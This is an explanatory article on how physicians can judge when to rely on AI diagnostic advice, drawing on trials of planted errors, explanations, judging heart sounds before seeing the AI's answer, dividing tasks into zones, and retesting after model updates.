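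A cue from other AIs has worked better. In their follow-up trial, Qazi and colleagues showed 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and each piece of advice came with a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families. This group had a 7.6-point gain (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which part of the display produced it.

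Testing with planted errors may also make this method look better than it is. The other three models were unlikely to make the same error that the researchers had inserted, but they may well share a model's own mistakes. In the Polish study, all five AIs missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and a traffic light based on other models could easily have shown green in those cases.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

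Mahdavi (2026) surveyed about 60 cardiologists, who wanted to be 65% to 69% confident in their initial diagnosis before disregarding an AI that contradicted it. Under the formula, on a yes-or-no question with independent errors and equal harms, a person should keep their own answer only if their confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy. The cardiologists' threshold therefore suits an AI that is right about two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a cardiologist who starts out 67% confident should be only about 26% confident after it disagrees.

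The cardiologists said they would handle disagreement by looking for more evidence, such as another test or a second opinion, instead of simply deferring. This is sensible, and often the best choice when checking is easy.

Confidence is also a poor substitute for a record of one's accuracy. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people online to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. In some conditions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than when they made the right one.

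### Knowing what evidence the AI has used

Overlapping evidence caused errors in two earlier experiments. Danish physicians counted a dipstick result twice, and GPT-4 often repeated diagnoses that physicians had already given it. Software could prevent some of these errors by listing what the AI received and keeping the physician's opinion out of the prompt until the AI has answered.

The opposite problem arises when the AI lacks a fact that the physician has. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time when the notes are complete, but a patient has just mentioned a symptom that isn't in the notes. The 85% figure no longer applies, and the physician should add the symptom and ask the AI again before deciding whether to rely on its answer or their own judgment.

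A list of an AI's inputs would not reveal everything, because the AI can receive a fact and give it too little weight. In a trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan, GPT-4o did better on average, but physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. Ihsan Qazi, who led the trial, said in a statement from LUMS, a university in Lahore, that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% probably reflects ordinary variation in scores, but physicians can at least learn to check for warning signs.

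Jain and colleagues found a promising way to show what an AI has used. They showed some raters only the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were correct 64% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing this evidence helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, probably because an AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found a useful source.

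### Finding out who was right

The evidence on feedback is mixed. The trivia teams got better at choosing between AIs over several rounds, but the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome immediately and still believed false labels.

Physicians in a clinic learn outcomes late, if at all, and each sees too few of them. A physician who handles two cases of a certain kind a month would need more than eight years to collect 200. Hospitals can pool cases from many physicians and tally the outcomes. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, argues that hospitals should continuously track an AI tool's performance, as they already know how to do for older prediction software.

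### Explanations and prompts to think first

Since people often lack this information, researchers have tried to make them examine advice more carefully. Explanations are the most common remedy, and their value seems to depend on whether they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In an example from Passi and colleagues, if an AI says only that a maze has a path through it, the user has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the path, the user can see at a glance whether it crosses a wall.

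Few medical questions have answers that a physician can verify by reading a single line. A physician can check a quoted blood result against the record in seconds, but no single line proves that a patient has myasthenia gravis.

Some explanations reduce overreliance on AI but increase underuse. Passi and colleagues describe a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which people saw arguments both for and against a claim. Accuracy was about 20% higher in cases where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong. But Jain and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that two-sided explanations increase underuse. A user who sees a good case against every answer has a reason to doubt the correct ones too.

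Sources may do more than explanations to help people judge AI suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Sources don't always help, though. The dermatology physicians who used CORA often gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the wrong one.

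Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them why the AI might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these interventions can reduce overreliance, but people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions helped least with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

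Bo and colleagues measured both errors when they tested three interventions:

- a warning to verify the AI's answer
- highlighting on the words the model was least certain of
- hints in place of a direct answer.

The warning, the hints and the highlighting all tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. In the signal detection model, they mostly made people stricter about accepting advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The warning improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jar task. The hints made people better at keeping their own correct answers in both tasks, but people took much longer to work through them. Highlighting had the least effect.

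A prompt that causes two extra cases of underuse for each case of overreliance it prevents may still be worth using if wrongly following the AI could kill a patient and wrongly ignoring it would only delay treatment by a day. But a hospital that measured only overreliance would not know about the added underuse.

### What training can and cannot claim

The trial with 58 Pakistani physicians is weaker evidence for training than it first seems, because every participant was trained. In *Nature Health*, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 60 physicians took a course on AI before researchers randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4o. Everyone could use conventional resources and had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference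 was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups spent about the same time on each case.

But everyone took the course, so the 27.5-point gain measures how much GPT-4o helped trained physicians, not how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from GPT-4o, or far less. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), correctly describes it as a test of access to AI, but the announcement of Qazi's later talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, credits the whole gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention".

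Untrained American physicians gained 2 points from GPT-4 in 2023, but they already scored 74% without it, so they had much less room to improve than the Pakistani physicians. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to the AI's own score each group closed. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points above the Pakistani physicians who used it, which puts it about 39 points above those who didn't. Access therefore closed about 70% of the gap, compared with an eighth in the first American trial.

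That difference makes it plausible that training helped. But American physicians in the second diagnosis trial closed between 58% and 83% of the gap after only a short demonstration of how to paste in a case. Their tool also synthesized the two opinions for them. Learning to give the AI the whole case takes minutes, and physicians may need that more than a 20-hour course.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then randomly assign each group to work with or without GPT-4o. If access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27 points among trained physicians and 15 among untrained ones, the course would have added 12 points to the benefit. Some cases should also contain wrong advice, because if almost all the advice is good, a course that only persuades physicians to accept more of it will look excellent. The results for trained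 physicians in Qazi's experiment with planted errors show why such cases are needed.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* has a similar weakness. It found that general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after a tailored course than they had before the course. The comparison can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the AI, and the doctors who chose to finish the course and both tests were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

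Training could also protect the skill people need to judge advice. Bihorac describes a Chinese trial with fourth-year medical students, in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried one difficult case alone. Among those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The figures come from a single case and leave out about a fifth of the students, but they suggest that an AI can build skill if it makes people do the reasoning.

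### Judging heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer

Physicians who record their own view before seeing the AI's have an independent opinion to compare with it. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode recommends this in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to build it into their software. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether recording a view first protects people from an AI that gradually fails.

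The participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

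Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There was no sign of the protection that the researchers had expected from having participants judge before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though that gap could be due to chance.

Participants' accuracy in recognising the heart sounds before they saw the AI's advice did not clearly decline, but they then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

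That was a reasonable inference at first. If an AI is right 96% of the time, someone who is right 75% of the time should usually defer to it. But that person would expect to disagree with the AI on only about 27% of recordings, compared with 75% if it were always wrong. A sharp rise in disagreement is therefore a warning even when nobody knows the right answers. Yet only 12.5% of participants reported noticing a decline in reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes.

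Software could count disagreements automatically if people recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Judging first may therefore help a hospital monitor an AI even if it doesn't help the physician with the next patient. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures.

The experiment was a severe test because real AI systems rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, but more experienced physicians did no better, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

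### Dividing the work in advance

A hospital can apply the decision rule beforehand to whole types of task, so that physicians don't have to apply it to each piece of advice. A framework in the journal *NEJM AI* uses four zones for this. In the simplest version, the physician decides in the human-dominant zone and the AI decides in the AI-dominant zone. In the hybrid review zone, both assess the case. If their answers conflict, the case moves to the disagreement resolution zone for a further step, such as another test or a second physician's opinion.

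To assign tasks to zones, a hospital needs to know how accurate the physicians and the AI are and how far their errors overlap. Bihorac suggests a way to find out before buying a tool, which is to give a physician and the AI the same case and have each record an impression before seeing the other's. Suppose a hospital does this for 100 cases of each of three yes-or-no questions:

| | Will two drugs interact? | Can a frail patient go home? | Does a breathless patient need a heart scan? |
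|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96 | 70 | 82 |
| Physician right | 80 | 88 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 2 | 17 |
| Only the physician right | 0 | 20 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Zone | AI-dominant | Human-dominant | Hybrid review |

For drug interactions, the physicians make every mistake that the AI makes and 16 more, so they can't improve on it. For decisions about whether patients can go home, the AI could correct only two of the physicians' errors, and its wrong advice could lead them to change 20 right answers to wrong ones. For heart scans, the physicians and the AI have similar accuracy but make different mistakes. They agree on 70 of 100 cases and are right on 65 of those. If a second physician settles 80% of the 30 disagreements correctly, 89 cases end up right, compared with 82 for the AI alone.

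This division gives 273 right answers out of 300 (96 + 88 + 89). The AI alone would give 248 and the physicians alone 246. The extra seven right answers on heart scans require second opinions in 30 cases, which take five hours at ten minutes each. The hospital would have to decide whether the extra right answers are worth that time.

Accuracy alone would not have shown which zone the heart scans belong in. If the physicians had made all 18 of the AI's errors and four more, the AI would still be 82% accurate and the physicians 78%, but a physician could never correct the AI, so the task would belong in the AI-dominant zone. The 2026 proposal to let AI decide without a physician amounts to a prediction that this zone will come to cover much of medicine.

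Jain and colleagues tested a similar division with real data, using the AI's confidence instead of the type of task. The AI decided the sentences it was more than 62% confident about, and a majority of human raters decided the rest. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff partly because it worked well on these sentences, which may exaggerate the gain. However, a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

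The task was fact-checking, and the raters were not experts. A clinic would also find it harder to keep cases in their zones. A question about drug interactions may become a question of whether a confused patient is taking the drugs at all, and someone has to notice that the task has changed.

### Why the map needs retesting

A new model that is better on average can still make results worse if people keep dividing the work as they did before. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on whether frail patients can go home from 70 to 92, lowers its accuracy on drug interactions from 96 to 85, and leaves heart scans unchanged. The AI's total across the three tasks rises from 248 to 259. But if the hospital keeps its old division of work, its own total falls from 273 to 262. Physicians still decide who goes home, so the hospital doesn't benefit from the AI's improvement on that task, and it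 takes the full 11-point loss on drug interactions because nobody checks the AI's answers.

Developers replace models quickly. Qazi's team used GPT-4o in trials that ran until August 2025 and ChatGPT-5.1 in the follow-up published in 2026. Updates can also change more than accuracy. A clinician's faulty reasoning badly misled GPT-4o but hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro, so agreement from GPT-4o is weaker evidence that the clinician is right.

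People also change with experience. When Jain and colleagues retested raters from the same pool after they had gained experience, the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Dividing the work still beat the AI alone, but the quotations no longer made a clear difference to the raters. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working unaided.

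Retesting can take less work than the initial testing. If a hospital has saved its physicians' independent answers to a set of cases, it can run a new model on the same cases and recalculate accuracy and overlap. It will need new cases from time to time, because its patients and physicians change and old cases may end up in a model's training data.

The AI-dominant zone needs the closest monitoring because no physician routinely sees those cases. In the example, a hospital that rechecked 50 randomly chosen answers on drug interactions each month would expect to find two errors before the update and seven or eight after it.
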